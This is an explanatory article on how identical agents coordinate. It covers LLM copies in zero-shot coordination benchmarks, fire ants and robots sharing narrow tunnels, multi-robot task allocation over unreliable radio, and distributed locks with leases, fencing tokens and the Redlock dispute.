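Other-Play is a training method that leads agents to this answer. Each agent practises with a copy of itself, while the labels of interchangeable parts of the game are randomly swapped for each of them. A habit such as "pull the third lever" then stops working, but "pull the odd one" still works. Agents that practise without this relabelling learn to score 1.0 with themselves but fail with partners trained separately. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) adds a two-stage lever game in which agents using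 Other-Play also need a common rule for breaking ties.

The odd lever doesn't help agents that must choose different levers, because both would pull it. Without numbers or meaningful labels, they can only randomize.

Copies of a language model share a language, so labels mean something to them, but they can easily overestimate how much. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested this with a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal without losing points by leaving a light on or off, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob reads her signal correctly with probability q and always guesses, they average 20q − 10 points. This beats the certain 5 points from removing the wall only if q is above 3/4.

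GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time and turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not learn from the light which animal it had seen. The model acted as if it and its copy shared a natural code, but it had no consistent one. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for the cat, so it coordinated with copies of itself but not reliably with other models.

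Other agents in the study tried to base a code on alphabetical order, in which "cat" comes before "dog". This fails if one partner reads the game in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

### Thirteen models and their copies

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran about 53,000 instances of one-shot games with 13 models. They told each model only that the other players were running the same model. They also rotated the action labels so that a habit of choosing the first one would not look like coordination. Some of the games involve conflicts of interest. In two others, both players simply gain by coordinating, which means choosing the same action in one game and different actions in the other.

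The scores compare each pair with a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. A score of 0 matches the worst equilibrium in which both players follow the same strategy, +1 is the best joint result, and −1 is the worst joint result. In the simplest parting game, with two actions and equal payoffs, players who each flip a fair coin score 0, and players who always collide score −1.

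Most of the smaller, downloadable models scored above 0 when their copies had to choose the same target. When the copies had to choose different targets, several models scored below −0.5, including Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 2 9B. In the simplest game, a score of −0.5 means the copies choose different targets only one time in four, half as often as if they flipped coins.

Two stronger models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well at both, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 at parting. Copies that share one set of probabilities can't score that high at parting, because the best they can do is flip fair coins, so something must have distinguished the two copies. Sinishaw and colleagues treat the copies as having no player number to break the tie, but their test queries one as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. The stronger models may have used that difference.

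Larger groups did worse. In games between two teams of two or three agents, eight of the 11 smaller models scored below 0 even when both teams gained by making similar choices. The two stronger models didn't play the team games because of the cost.

### Eight targets in ten steps

Real teams often have to split up for one task and work together on the next. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DivvyBench, a test that requires both. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, called Leader and Follower, have ten steps to take eight targets, such as coloured balls on a table. Their reasoning mode is switched off. In each step, the agents choose simultaneously and then see the result. An agent can take a light ball only if the other doesn't reach for it in the same step, while a heavy ball needs both agents at once.

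Each method had 150 episodes with only light balls, 150 with only heavy balls, and 150 with four of each. An episode counts as a success only if the agents take all eight balls.

| What the agents do before they choose | Light balls (parting) | Heavy balls (meeting) | Four of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reason about the scene and pick the most useful action | 40.7% | 96.7% | 56.7% |
| Look for the option that stands out | 47.3% | 42.0% | 50.0% |
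| Reject any choice based on an arbitrary convention | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Predict the other agent and respond | 72.7% | 86.7% | 54.0% |
| Theory of Scene | 99.3% | 100% | 99.3% |

As expected, copies using plain reasoning almost always manage to choose the same target but do poorly at choosing different ones. The results depend on the model, however. With GPT-OSS-20B, plain reasoning succeeded 92.7% of the time with light balls and 83.3% with heavy ones.

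The table doesn't include agents that choose at random, but their results can be calculated. With light balls, two agents that choose uniformly at random among the remaining balls choose different ones with probability 7/8, then 5/6, 3/4 and 1/2 as fewer balls remain. The product of these, 27%, is the probability that they finish in the minimum of four steps. But the ten-step limit allows six collisions, so they finish within the limit in about 98% of episodes. Random choice would therefore beat every method in the table except Theory of Scene. With heavy balls, it would succeed about once in 1,800 episodes.

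### Randomness and roles

A language model's temperature setting controls how random its choice of words is. Yuan and colleagues removed the Leader and Follower labels, so that both agents had the same description, and varied the temperature while keeping the Theory of Scene instructions. The agents succeeded with light balls 0.7% of the time at temperature 0, 12.7% at 0.7, and 11.3% at 1.0. They always succeeded with heavy balls.

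Yuan and colleagues conclude that randomness cannot replace a real difference between the agents, but this is too strong for light balls, where choosing uniformly at random would get 98%. Even at a higher temperature, the model evidently still strongly prefers certain balls, so its choices are far from uniform.

Roles alone didn't help either. At temperature 0 and without the Theory of Scene instructions, the agents never finished the light balls, with or without the labels, because the label "Leader" doesn't specify which balls to take. With the instructions, agents labeled A0 and A1 succeeded 92.7% of the time at temperature 0, and agents labeled Leader and Follower succeeded 100% of the time. Success with heavy balls was 100% with any labels.

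### Predicting a copy

Prediction is self-defeating when identical agents must choose different targets. If one agent predicts that the other will choose red and so chooses blue, the other makes the same prediction and also chooses blue. They collide, and both predictions are wrong.

The measurements fit this argument. With light balls, agents predicted the other's choice correctly 34% of the time on the first step and about 30% afterwards, so seeing the other's past choices didn't help. With heavy balls, their predictions were correct about 92% of the time, but agents already succeeded there using plain reasoning without prediction. Prediction still raised success with light balls from 40.7% to 72.7%, probably because even poor predictions sometimes send the agents in different directions. It lowered success with heavy balls from 96.7% to 86.7% for the same reason. Two more elaborate prediction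 methods did no better at either task.

### Reasoning from the shared scene

Theory of Scene has each agent read the situation instead of the other agent's mind. Its prompt asks for these steps.

1. Describe what is left to do.
2. Decide whether the agents could all work on the same targets or already have separate parts.
3. Decide whether each target needs all the agents together, only one of them, or several in sequence.
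4. Put the targets in an order that every agent can work out. If a target needs everyone, take the first one in that order. If it needs only one agent, take the share that matches your role.

If the red, blue, green and yellow balls are heavy, both agents start with the red one. When only light balls remain, the Leader takes the orange one and the Follower takes one of another colour.

The prompt gives both agents the rule for sharing, so their division of labour is largely a convention, although Yuan and colleagues say that the agents derive it themselves. The model mainly has to recognize which part of the rule applies. When Yuan and colleagues removed step 3, success fell to 83.3% with light balls, 76.0% with heavy balls and 18.0% with four of each. Removing step 2 made almost no difference in DivvyBench.

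Recognizing the type of target may therefore matter more than the roles. Suppose two agents without roles always take the first heavy ball on the list, then choose evenly at random once only light balls are left. With four heavy and four light balls, they need four steps for the heavy ones, which leaves six steps for two successful rounds with the light ones. They would finish in time in about 95% of runs. Theory of Scene still wastes fewer steps. With only light balls, its agents took nothing in 15% of steps, compared with roughly a quarter for random choice.

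The common order is also a possible weakness. Yuan and colleagues tested it by showing the two agents the same balls in different orders. Plain reasoning's success at parting rose from 40.7% to 92.0%, because each agent tended to start at the top of its own list, but its success at meeting fell from 96.7% to 0.7%. Theory of Scene still succeeded 99.3% of the time at parting and 92.0% at meeting, and fell to 80.7% with four of each. Its agents often switched to alphabetical order, which both could still work out. Both agents saw the same names, so the test doesn't cover agents that have different names for the same target, such as "cat" and *Katze*.

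### Remembering past rounds

Theory of Scene hardly needed a memory of the other agent's actions. Without that memory, the success rate was 98.7% with light balls and 100% with heavy ones. Memory may be more useful to agents that have to find a rule for themselves.

*LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) places copies of a model around a ring of 3, 5 or 11 positions. Each copy chooses one of two colours and tries to differ from both neighbours. Because the number of positions is odd, the best possible result is one pair of matching neighbours. If all the copies start with the same colour and all switch to avoid their neighbours, they match again, and this can continue forever.

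Each copy sees its own and its neighbours' past colours, and can write private notes for its next turn. In the table, 100% means the group had only the one unavoidable conflict throughout, and 0% means it did no better on average than at the start. Each result comes from five runs of 15 steps.

| Player | 3 positions | 5 positions | 11 positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 72.5% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
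| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.2% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Program that updates its colour with probability 0.3 | 75.0% | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Random colours | 68.8% | 54.4% | 50.0% |

Both models had the same memory, so memory alone doesn't explain o3's success. In their notes, copies of o3 went from avoiding their neighbours' colours to waiting a turn before switching. Waiting would not help if all the copies did it at once, but in one run with five positions, three copies held their colours while the other two kept switching, which ended the loop. A simple program that made random choices still came closer to the best result on every ring, although o3 was better at keeping that result once it reached it.

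The smaller model o3-mini failed on the ring of three until Parsaee and colleagues gave it o3's final notes. It then succeeded in two of three trials, so it could evidently follow a rule that it had not found itself.

LoopBench tests only whether copies can make different choices. In Ilami and Heydari's *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), ten copies of a small model instead try to make their numbers add up to a hidden target. Each copy picks a number from 0 to 50, knowing only whether the last sum was too high or too low. Groups generally came closer to the target when more copies could see each other's past numbers, though the improvement wasn't steady.

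In a few extra LoopBench trials, GPT-5.1 found a rule that doesn't rely on chance. Each position on the ring has a number, and one copy wrote in its notes that when all the colours keep matching, the copy with the smallest number should switch and the others should stay. On a ring of three, this rule reaches the best possible result in one move.

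## Ants in a tunnel and robots with a failing radio

When two ants meet head-on in a narrow tunnel, neither can pass until one moves, whereas language models that reach for the same ball can try again. Fire ants still dig quickly in tunnels only about two ants wide, with traffic in both directions and no lanes.

In *Collective clog control* (2018), Aguilar, Monaenkova and colleagues filmed groups of about 30 fire ants digging in wet glass beads for 48 hours. They painted the ants different colours to tell them apart. Depending on how wet the beads were, 22% or 31% of the ants never entered the tunnel. Among those that did, a few did most of the work, and their Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone works equally and 1 if one worker does everything, averaged 0.75.

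The idle ants served as a reserve, able to dig when the busiest ants were removed. In a three-hour test described in the *Supplementary Materials for Collective clog control*, the five busiest of 30 ants accounted for 74% of all sightings in the tunnel. The researchers took those five out and let the others dig for another three hours. The tunnel grew by 0.67 millimetres per ant, compared with 0.58 before, so the total growth was about 17 millimetres in both runs. The ants that were now busiest also accounted for 74% of sightings, up from 10% in the first run.

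Ants that had entered the tunnel sometimes turned back without a pellet of soil. This happened on 18% to 26% of trips in the first three hours of the long experiments, and in more than half of those cases other ants were crowding the end of the tunnel. More ants turned back when the tunnel was busier.

Four ants can block a tunnel permanently if none of them turns back. Two go down side by side, two come up side by side, and each pair occupies the space that the other needs. This is a deadlock. An ant that turns back gives up the space it holds, which removes one of the four conditions necessary for deadlock. Staying out of the tunnel also helps, because it makes it less likely that so many ants meet.

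### Why unequal work is faster

Aguilar and colleagues simulated 30 ants in a tunnel two cells wide, where a blocked ant turned back with probability 0.34. In one version, every ant went straight back in after dropping its pellet. In the other, each ant had its own probability of going back in, taken from measured differences between real ants. The group with unequal probabilities dug about as fast as the real ants. Groups whose ants all went straight back in dug fastest when they were small, and larger ones slowed as jams formed. Adding ants to a large group with unequal probabilities hardly changed its speed.

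The researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best solutions, to search for the fastest division of work. Whether it started from equal or very unequal shares, it soon reached a division much like the ants'. In tunnels three or four cells wide, the division mattered less.

The comparison of the two groups doesn't prove that inequality itself helps, because the unequal ants also entered the tunnel less often overall. Lowering every ant's activity equally would thin out the traffic too. A simpler model separates the two effects. Its tunnel is so narrow that only the first ant to enter can reach the end, and any ants that follow must turn round before the first can get out. The average time for one successful trip is

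T = 1/(αv) + 2L/v + (1/S)(L/d + 1), where d = ½(1/α − v/S).

L is the length of the tunnel, v is the ants' walking speed, αv is the rate at which they enter, and S is the rate at which a blocked ant turns round. The three terms are the wait for an ant to enter, the walk there and back, and the time all the ants in the tunnel need to turn round. An ant typically walks a distance d before it meets one coming out, so L/d is roughly the number of ants in the way. A higher entry rate reduces the first term but increases the third.

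With the values used in the simulations, equal ants dig fastest when the tunnel is empty 46% of the time. Entering half as often reduces digging by a quarter. Entering one and a half times as often reduces it by about four fifths, although the formula is unreliable for jams this severe. Like slotted ALOHA senders, equal ants can reduce idle time only by causing more collisions. Inequality therefore does more than reduce traffic, because a single ant that always goes straight back in avoids both idle time and collisions. By the same formula, it would dig 2.6 times as fast as the best equal group.

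Ants can divide up the work without anyone choosing which of them do it. When simulated ants raised their entry rate by about 11% after each successful trip and lowered it by 10% after each blocked one, groups of initially identical ants quickly split, with about half working and the rest idle. Chance creates the first differences between the ants, and success then reinforces them. The removal test shows that real ants adjust to the traffic, but not whether they learn this way.

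A tunnel two ants wide is blocked only when two ants are side by side. *Emergent Workload Inequality in Collective Excavation* (2026) calculates from this that the chance of a blockage at any given point rises with the square of the number of ants inside. Doubling the number of ants therefore quadruples the number of blockages, so ants outside have a strong reason to stay out.

### The same rules on robots

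Aguilar and colleagues then built robots that dug up clumps of magnetic plastic shells. The tunnel was three robot widths but only one and a half robot lengths across, so the robots had difficulty turning around. They followed one of three sets of instructions.

- Eager robots went straight back in after delivering a load.
- Retreating robots also went straight back in, but turned back if they had not reached the end of the tunnel within a set time.
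- Unequal robots each had their own probability of going back in, based on the ant measurements.

With four robots, both retreating and unequal groups delivered more loads per minute than eager ones. When all four were eager, a third robot often arrived before two stuck robots had separated, and the jam grew until it blocked the whole tunnel. Unequal work made these jams rarer, and retreating made them shorter. The simulations suggest that the two rules work best together, but the robots never used both at once. The tests included at most four robots, with three trials per condition, so they provide little evidence about large groups.

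In a later study, *Toward Task Capable Active Matter* (2025), each digging robot became more likely to dig after a successful trip and less likely after a failed one. This led to an unequal division of work that no one had assigned. The study's simulations also show that robots should give up less readily in a longer tunnel, because turning back deep inside wastes a long trip.

### When another robot makes things worse

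Robots can get in each other's way in open space too. In a foraging task, they search an arena for small objects called pucks and carry them home, and each must dodge any robot it meets. Lerman and Galstyan modelled this in 2002 by tracking how many robots are searching, carrying pucks or avoiding each other. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems* explains that robots in a very crowded arena would spend all their time avoiding each other and bring nothing home.

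A simplified version shows why total output can peak. Suppose each robot loses 5% of its working time for every other robot in the arena. With N robots, each produces 1 − 0.05(N − 1) times as much as it would alone, and the group produces N times that.

| Robots | Output per robot | Total output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
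| 20 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The eleventh robot adds 0.5 but takes 0.05 from each of the other ten, so the group gains nothing. After that, every new robot reduces the total. Output peaks and then falls only if dodging takes more time as the arena fills up, for example because a robot that avoids one neighbour runs into the next. If each encounter took a fixed amount of time and led to no others, total output would level off instead.

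Output per robot falls in both versions, so a falling average doesn't mean a group is too large. The designer has to check whether adding one more robot still raises total output. *Towards Swarm Calculus* (2012) fits a similar curve, with a term for interference, to Lerman and Galstyan's results.

### Selling tasks over a bad radio

Foraging robots can take any puck they find, but robots that must visit a list of places need to divide the list. They often do this by auction, and a robot bids low when it can do a task with little effort. The group uses the bids to find the robot best placed for each task; the robots don't compete for profit.

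1. One robot, the auctioneer, announces the tasks.
2. Each robot that hears the announcement works out its cost for each task, such as the distance, and sends it as a bid.
3. The auctioneer gives each task to the lowest bidder it has heard from and sends that robot an award.
4. The winner sends back an acknowledgement and sets off.
5. If no acknowledgement arrives, the auctioneer does the task itself.

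A lost bid does little harm here, because the task goes to a robot that is slightly further away. If an award is lost, the auctioneer has more work, but the task still gets done once. *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments* (Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, 2020) points out that a lost acknowledgement puts two robots on the same task. The auctioneer could avoid this by taking silence to mean acceptance, but then a lost award would leave the task with no robot.

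The auctioneer can repeat the award until it gets an acknowledgement or runs out of tries. If the radio loses one message in ten, three tries are nearly always enough. The next table is for a much worse radio, which loses each message independently with 50% probability.

| Tries | Only the winner goes | Both go | Only the auctioneer goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 29.7% | 12.5% |
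| 10 | 94.4% | 5.5% | 0.1% |

Here three tries cause more duplicated visits than one try does, because more awards get through but many of the acknowledgements still don't. Duplicates become rare only with more than three tries.

Otte and colleagues compared six kinds of auction, in simulation and on real quadrotor drones, with radios that ranged from perfect to useless. Many of the auctions performed about equally well with perfect communication but degraded differently as it got worse. The G-Prim auction and a version of it with repeated rounds held up relatively well when communication was poor. Auctions with several rounds generally performed better if the auctioneer also repeated the results of earlier rounds, which gives a robot that missed its award another chance to receive it.

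### Agreeing without an auctioneer

An auction depends on one robot that all the others can reach. In the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA), each robot keeps its own record of which robot has won each task, and the robots try to make their records match.

1. Each robot plans a route by adding one task at a time, always choosing the one that fits in best. It may add a task only if its bid beats the best bid it knows of. The resulting list of tasks is its bundle.
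2. It enters its own name and bid next to each of these tasks in its table of winners, and sends the table to the others.
3. When it receives another robot's table, it keeps the better bid for each task. A fixed rule, such as preferring the lower-numbered robot, settles ties.
4. If it has been outbid for a task, it drops that task and every task that it added later, because its bids for those assumed that it would be passing by.
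5. It fills the gaps with new tasks, and the process repeats until the tables stop changing.

A bid that fails to arrive does more harm here than in an auction. *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication* (Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with four robots. Three exchange their costs and choose different targets, but the fourth is cut off and heads for a target that the first robot is already approaching. The first and fourth robots each have a table that looks correct to them.

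A task can also end up with no robot. Suppose robot A gives up task X because B has made a better bid. Then C outbids B for a task earlier in B's bundle, so B drops X as well and fills its bundle with other tasks. If B's message about this is lost, A's records still show B doing X. This is a stale read, and X stays undone until some robot considers it again.

Both errors, duplicated tasks and unassigned tasks, have occurred in simulations of drone radio networks when messages were lost. *Performance of the asynchronous consensus based bundle algorithm in lossy network environments* (Rantanen, Modares and colleagues, 2018) reported them for ACBBA, a version of CBBA that adds timestamps so that robots don't have to send their messages at the same moment. A follow-up, *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (2019), also found both.

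### Gentle and sharp failures

Nayak and colleagues simulated five methods, including ACBBA, with message loss from 0% to 100%. They ran each method 50 times at each level of loss and measured the longest distance any robot travelled, which determines how long the mission takes. When the robots knew all the targets in advance, ACBBA generally produced the shortest distances with good communication. With poor communication it still did well on distance, but other methods sent fewer messages. When the robots also had to search for the targets, a simpler method called CBAA, in which each robot claims only one task at a time, was usually the better choice with poor communication.

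The distances were so much greater at 100% loss that Nayak and colleagues left this level out of one of their plots. Even the few messages that arrived at the next-highest loss level, fewer than 5%, helped a great deal. The robots ran their method and sent messages every tenth of a second, so on average one message got through about every 2.2 seconds. In that time, a robot travelled only about 13 units on a map 100 units wide. Frequent repetition thus made a very bad radio usable, though slow. Messages lost in long bursts would leave longer gaps.

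*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) reports a harder test, in which four simulated robots had to agree on a complete plan before moving. They divided ten targets among themselves by exchanging messages in rounds. A plan was complete if every target appeared exactly once, and stable if it then stayed the same for more than ten rounds. The robots had 500 rounds to reach a complete and stable plan. The table shows how many of 100 attempts succeeded.

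| Method | How a robot decides | Complete / stable, no loss | Complete / stable, 50% loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACBBA | Bids on a bundle of tasks | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| PI | Claims the tasks that add least to its route | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| DGA | Improves plans for the whole team with a genetic algorithm and shares them | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |
| HIPC | Predicts the others' plans, then settles any conflicts | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
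| DMCHBA | Works out the best assignment for the whole team and takes its own part | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

ACBBA and PI often found a complete plan but then changed it, which resembles livelock. DGA instead failed because, in this test, its robots sent whole plans in fragments, and a robot could use a plan only after receiving every fragment. If half the messages were lost, a plan split into ten fragments and sent once would arrive complete about once in 1,000 times. With 25 or 50 targets, DGA never produced a complete plan, even at 25% loss.

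The perfect scores of HIPC and DMCHBA are less impressive than they look. All the robots knew every target and starting position, so they could calculate the same plan separately. DMCHBA sent no messages in this test, so message loss could not affect it. Its robots followed a convention, and the test gave them the shared knowledge this requires.

In Lott and Honary's main experiment, the robots moved while they planned and had to learn each other's positions over the unreliable radio. When messages could be lost, DMCHBA's robots averaged 1.7 duplicated visits per mission because they no longer calculated from the same information. The next table shows the longest distance any robot travelled, in grid steps, averaged over 24 conditions with message loss.

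| Method | Longest distance travelled |
| --- | --- |
| DGA | 24.5 |
| DMCHBA | 24.8 |
| HIPC | 25.1 |
| CBAA | 26.0 |
| ACBBA | 26.9 |
| PI | 29.1 |

The differences are much smaller than in the planning test. DGA, which had almost never agreed on a plan at 50% loss, was now the best method. At 40% loss, its longest route was only 11% longer than with perfect communication. DGA now sent only changes to routes instead of whole plans, but the robots' ability to correct mistakes along the way probably mattered more. A robot removes a target from its list when it reaches the target or hears that another robot has. A misunderstanding therefore leads to a detour, whereas in the planning test it made the whole attempt fail.

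PI was the least robust of the six when the robots tried to minimize the group's total travel. Its average rose 69%, from 62.5 steps with perfect communication to 105.9 with message loss, while DGA's rose 25%. PI's robots also made 3.4 duplicate visits per ten-target mission, about three times as many as DGA's.

ACBBA did relatively worse here than in the 2020 comparison. Lott and Honary attribute this to the larger set of methods and the different way they ran them. One such difference may be that ACBBA's robots now sent only the entries that had changed, instead of the whole table every time, as in 2020. If a robot sends a change only once and the message is lost, the others may not learn of it until something else changes. Resending the whole table corrects the error automatically but uses more of the radio channel.

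Robots can also reduce the damage by claiming fewer tasks at a time, which leaves fewer claims that can go out of date. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), Lott and Honary varied how many tasks each robot planned ahead. Of the lengths they tried, planning two tasks ahead worked best for keeping the longest route short with ACBBA, PI and HIPC, averaged over perfect communication and 25% loss.

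All of Lott and Honary's results come from simulations in which the messages that kept robots from driving into the same cell always arrived, which is unrealistic. Real robots could lose those messages too and end up blocking each other like the diggers in the tunnel.

Bidding may not be worthwhile if the robots' information is poor. Kalra and Martinoli compared it with threshold rules, under which a robot responds to a task once the need for it passes a set level. Bidding was more efficient when the robots had accurate information, but when they didn't, threshold rules divided the tasks just as well using a fraction of the resources.

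## Locks whose holder may have crashed

When two robots both act as the winner of the same task, usually one of them makes a wasted trip, but programs that change the same file can destroy each other's work. They often use a lock to prevent this, as Ana could for the valve count at the waterworks.

The lock works until Ana's computer goes silent while holding it. The computer may have crashed, it may be slow, or the connection may be down. Ben can't find out which by asking, because for now he gets no answer in any of the three cases. If the computer has crashed and he waits, he waits forever. If it is only slow and he breaks the lock, he and Ana may both change the count.

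### Agreement when one agent may crash

The computers at the depot could try to agree among themselves on who holds the lock. Kleppmann (2016) notes that granting a lock shared between computers requires such agreement, which computer scientists call consensus. In 1985, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that no deterministic method can guarantee consensus if even one agent may crash.

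Their setting is easier than that of the two generals because every message arrives exactly once. But a message may take any length of time to arrive, the agents have no clocks to time each other with, and an agent can crash without warning. Each agent starts with a vote of 0 or 1, and all agents that reach a decision must choose the same value. Both outcomes must be possible, so the agents can't always choose 0.

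The proof shows that an unlucky order of events can keep the group undecided forever. A situation is open if the group could still reach either decision.

1. At least one starting situation is open. Suppose instead that the votes always settled the outcome in advance. Changing one vote at a time leads from a start that ends in 0 to a start that ends in 1, so somewhere along the way a single agent's vote makes the difference. If that agent crashes before it does anything, the others can't see its vote and must decide the same way in both cases, which is a contradiction.
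2. From any open situation, the network can deliver the oldest waiting message, perhaps after some others, and leave the situation open. Otherwise there would be a point at which the outcome depended on whether one particular agent had taken one more step. If that agent went silent just then, the others would have to decide without knowing whether it had.
3. The network can therefore go on like this forever. Every message arrives and every agent keeps working, but the group never decides.

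Nobody crashes in this endless run. The agents stay undecided only because their method must always allow for a crash.

Fischer and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't rule out solutions in practice. But the agents need something extra, such as realistic assumptions about timing, or must accept a method that finishes only with probability 1. The paper also gives a method that always works if more than half of the agents are running at the start and none of them dies later.

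The usual extra assumption is that an agent is dead if it has been silent for a set time, called a timeout. This is only a guess. Kleppmann recalls an incident at the software company GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. Agents using a 30-second timeout would have treated healthy senders as dead. A two-minute timeout would have prevented that mistake, but agents would then have to wait two minutes after every real crash.

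The harm done by wrongly guessing that an agent has crashed depends on what the timeout triggers. In consensus algorithms such as Paxos and Raft, a timeout only starts a new round of voting, and each decision needs a majority, so a wrong guess wastes time but can't produce two conflicting decisions. If a timeout releases a lock, a wrong guess lets a second agent in while the first is still working.

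### Leases

A lock that expires after a timeout is called a lease, a term from *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989). The paper's goal was to let workstations keep local copies of files from a central server without ever using an outdated copy. When a workstation fetches a file, the server also grants it a lease of, say, ten seconds, during which it can reread its copy without contacting the server. If someone wants to change the file, the server first gets the approval of every leaseholder or waits for the leases to expire. A crashed workstation therefore delays the change by at most ten seconds. To recover from its own crash, the server needs to store only the length of the longest lease it has granted. After restarting, it waits that long before allowing any changes.

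A short lease limits the delay after a crash, but the holder has to renew it more often. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a workstation that reads a file R times per second under a lease of t seconds contacts the server for a fraction 1/(1 + Rt) of its reads. They measured 0.864 reads per second, at which the workstation contacts the server for about 10% of reads with a ten-second lease and about 4% with a 30-second lease. They recommended short leases because the first few seconds of lease time provide most of the reduction in server contact.

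Leases still require the server's and holder's clocks to run at nearly the same rate, though they don't need to agree on the time of day. If each clock may be 10% off, the server may end a 30-second lease after 27 seconds while the holder keeps using it until second 33. For those six seconds, two agents may both act as the holder. The opposite error is harmless, since a holder that stops early only has to renew sooner. A careful holder therefore gives up its lease a little before it expires on the holder's own clock, and also subtracts the time the grant took to arrive from the lease's length.

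### A write that arrives too late

Gray and Cheriton's server both grants the leases and applies the changes, so it can hold a change back. A lock service usually grants leases on things it doesn't control, such as a file on another machine. Suppose agent A must add one valve to the valve count and agent B must add five. A takes a 30-second lease and then immediately freezes for 45 seconds.

| Second | Agent A | Agent B | Count in the file |
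| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Takes the lease, reads 10, freezes | Waits | 10 |
| 30 | Still frozen when its lease runs out | Takes the lease, reads 10 | 10 |
| 40 | Still frozen | Writes 15 | 15 |
| 45 | Wakes and writes 11 | Still holds the lease | 11 |

The shelf holds 16 valves, but the file lists 11. The lock service worked correctly, and B followed the rules. A didn't detect that it had been frozen, because it registered no gap between reading the count and writing it.

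Even if A checks the clock just before it writes, it might freeze between the check and the write. The network may also delay the write, as it did at GitHub. Kleppmann lists many reasons a program may stop. The most familiar is garbage collection, in which a program pauses to free memory it no longer needs. This normally takes a moment but has sometimes taken minutes. The database HBase once had this bug.

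### Fencing tokens

Kleppmann's remedy is a fencing token, a number that the lock service issues with each lease and increases every time. An agent includes its number in every request to the resource. The resource stores the highest number it has received and rejects any request with a lower one.

In the example, A gets number 33 and B gets 34. B's write at second 40 carries 34, and the file server records it. At second 45, A's write arrives with 33, and the server refuses it, so the count stays at 15. A learns that it has lost the lease, so it can ask for a new one, read 15 and write 16.

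Clients need to send the number with reads too. Suppose B sends its number only when it writes, at second 50. At second 45 the server has received nothing higher than 33, so it accepts A's 11. Five seconds later B writes 15, which it worked out from the old count of 10, and A's valve is lost from the count. If B had sent 34 with its read at second 30, the server would have refused A's write. This is why Kleppmann asks for tokens on every access to the resource.

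For fencing to work, the lock service must never issue a lower number after a higher one, even if some of its machines crash. The resource must store the highest number it has received and compare it with the number in each request before acting. A database can often do this, but an e-mail server, a pump or another company's website usually can't. Hazelcast, a company that sells a lock with fencing tokens, says in *Distributed Locks are Dead; Long Live Distributed Locks!* that every component of the system has to take part in the protocol.

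Tokens also don't undo half-finished work. If A must change two files and freezes after the first, the server will reject the second change but keep the first.

A resource can also check the lock itself instead of a number. The programs behind the AWS outage of October 2025 did this, according to a talk by AWS engineer Craig Howard, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The lock was a record in the same directory of network addresses that the programs were updating, and it named the holder and an expiry time. Each batch of changes first deleted this record, which worked only if the record still exactly matched what the holder had last written, and then recreated it. The directory applied either the whole batch or none of it, so if another program had taken the lock in the meantime, the deletion failed and nothing changed.

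Howard says this lock worked as intended. It let only one program write at a time, but it didn't stop the delayed program from writing its outdated plan. A rule like the fencing-token rule, applied to the plan's number instead of the lease's, would have blocked that write.

### The Redlock dispute

Redis is a fast data store that many programmers also use for locks. An agent takes a lock by creating an entry with an expiry time, provided the entry doesn't already exist. If there is only one Redis server and it crashes, the lock is lost. Adding a second server that copies the first doesn't fully solve this, because the first may crash after granting the lock but before the second has copied it.

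Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis, designed an algorithm called Redlock to survive such crashes. It uses several independent servers, normally five.

1. The agent notes the time.
2. It asks all five servers for the lock, with the same expiry time and a random value that identifies its request. It gives each server only a few milliseconds to answer.
3. It notes the time again. It has the lock only if at least three servers granted it and the lease has not already run out.
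4. The agent subtracts the time this took, and a small allowance for clock error, from the length of the lease. If a 30-second lease took two seconds to get and the allowance is 1%, the agent has 27.7 seconds left.
5. If it failed, it releases whatever it got and tries again after a random delay.

Two agents can't both hold the same lock on three of five servers, because at least one server would have to grant it to both. Up to two servers can crash without stopping the others.

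Kleppmann argued in February 2016 that Redlock was unsafe wherever an error would do real damage. He pointed out that it has no fencing tokens. Its random values are unique but don't increase, so a resource can't determine which of two values is newer. Adding a counter would be difficult, since a counter on one server is lost if that server fails, and counters on several servers get out of sync.

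He also showed how a faulty clock could break the majority argument. Suppose A gets the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3, and can't reach 4 and 5. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so the server drops A's lock early. B now gets the lock from 3, 4 and 5, and both agents have a majority. The same happens if server 3 crashes and restarts without having saved the lock. Redlock's instructions are to keep a crashed server out of use until all old leases have expired, but timing this wait also requires a reliable clock.

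In another of Kleppmann's examples, A requests the lock and freezes while the servers' answers are on their way. The leases expire, and B gets the lock from all five servers. A then resumes, reads the old answers and concludes that it has the lock.

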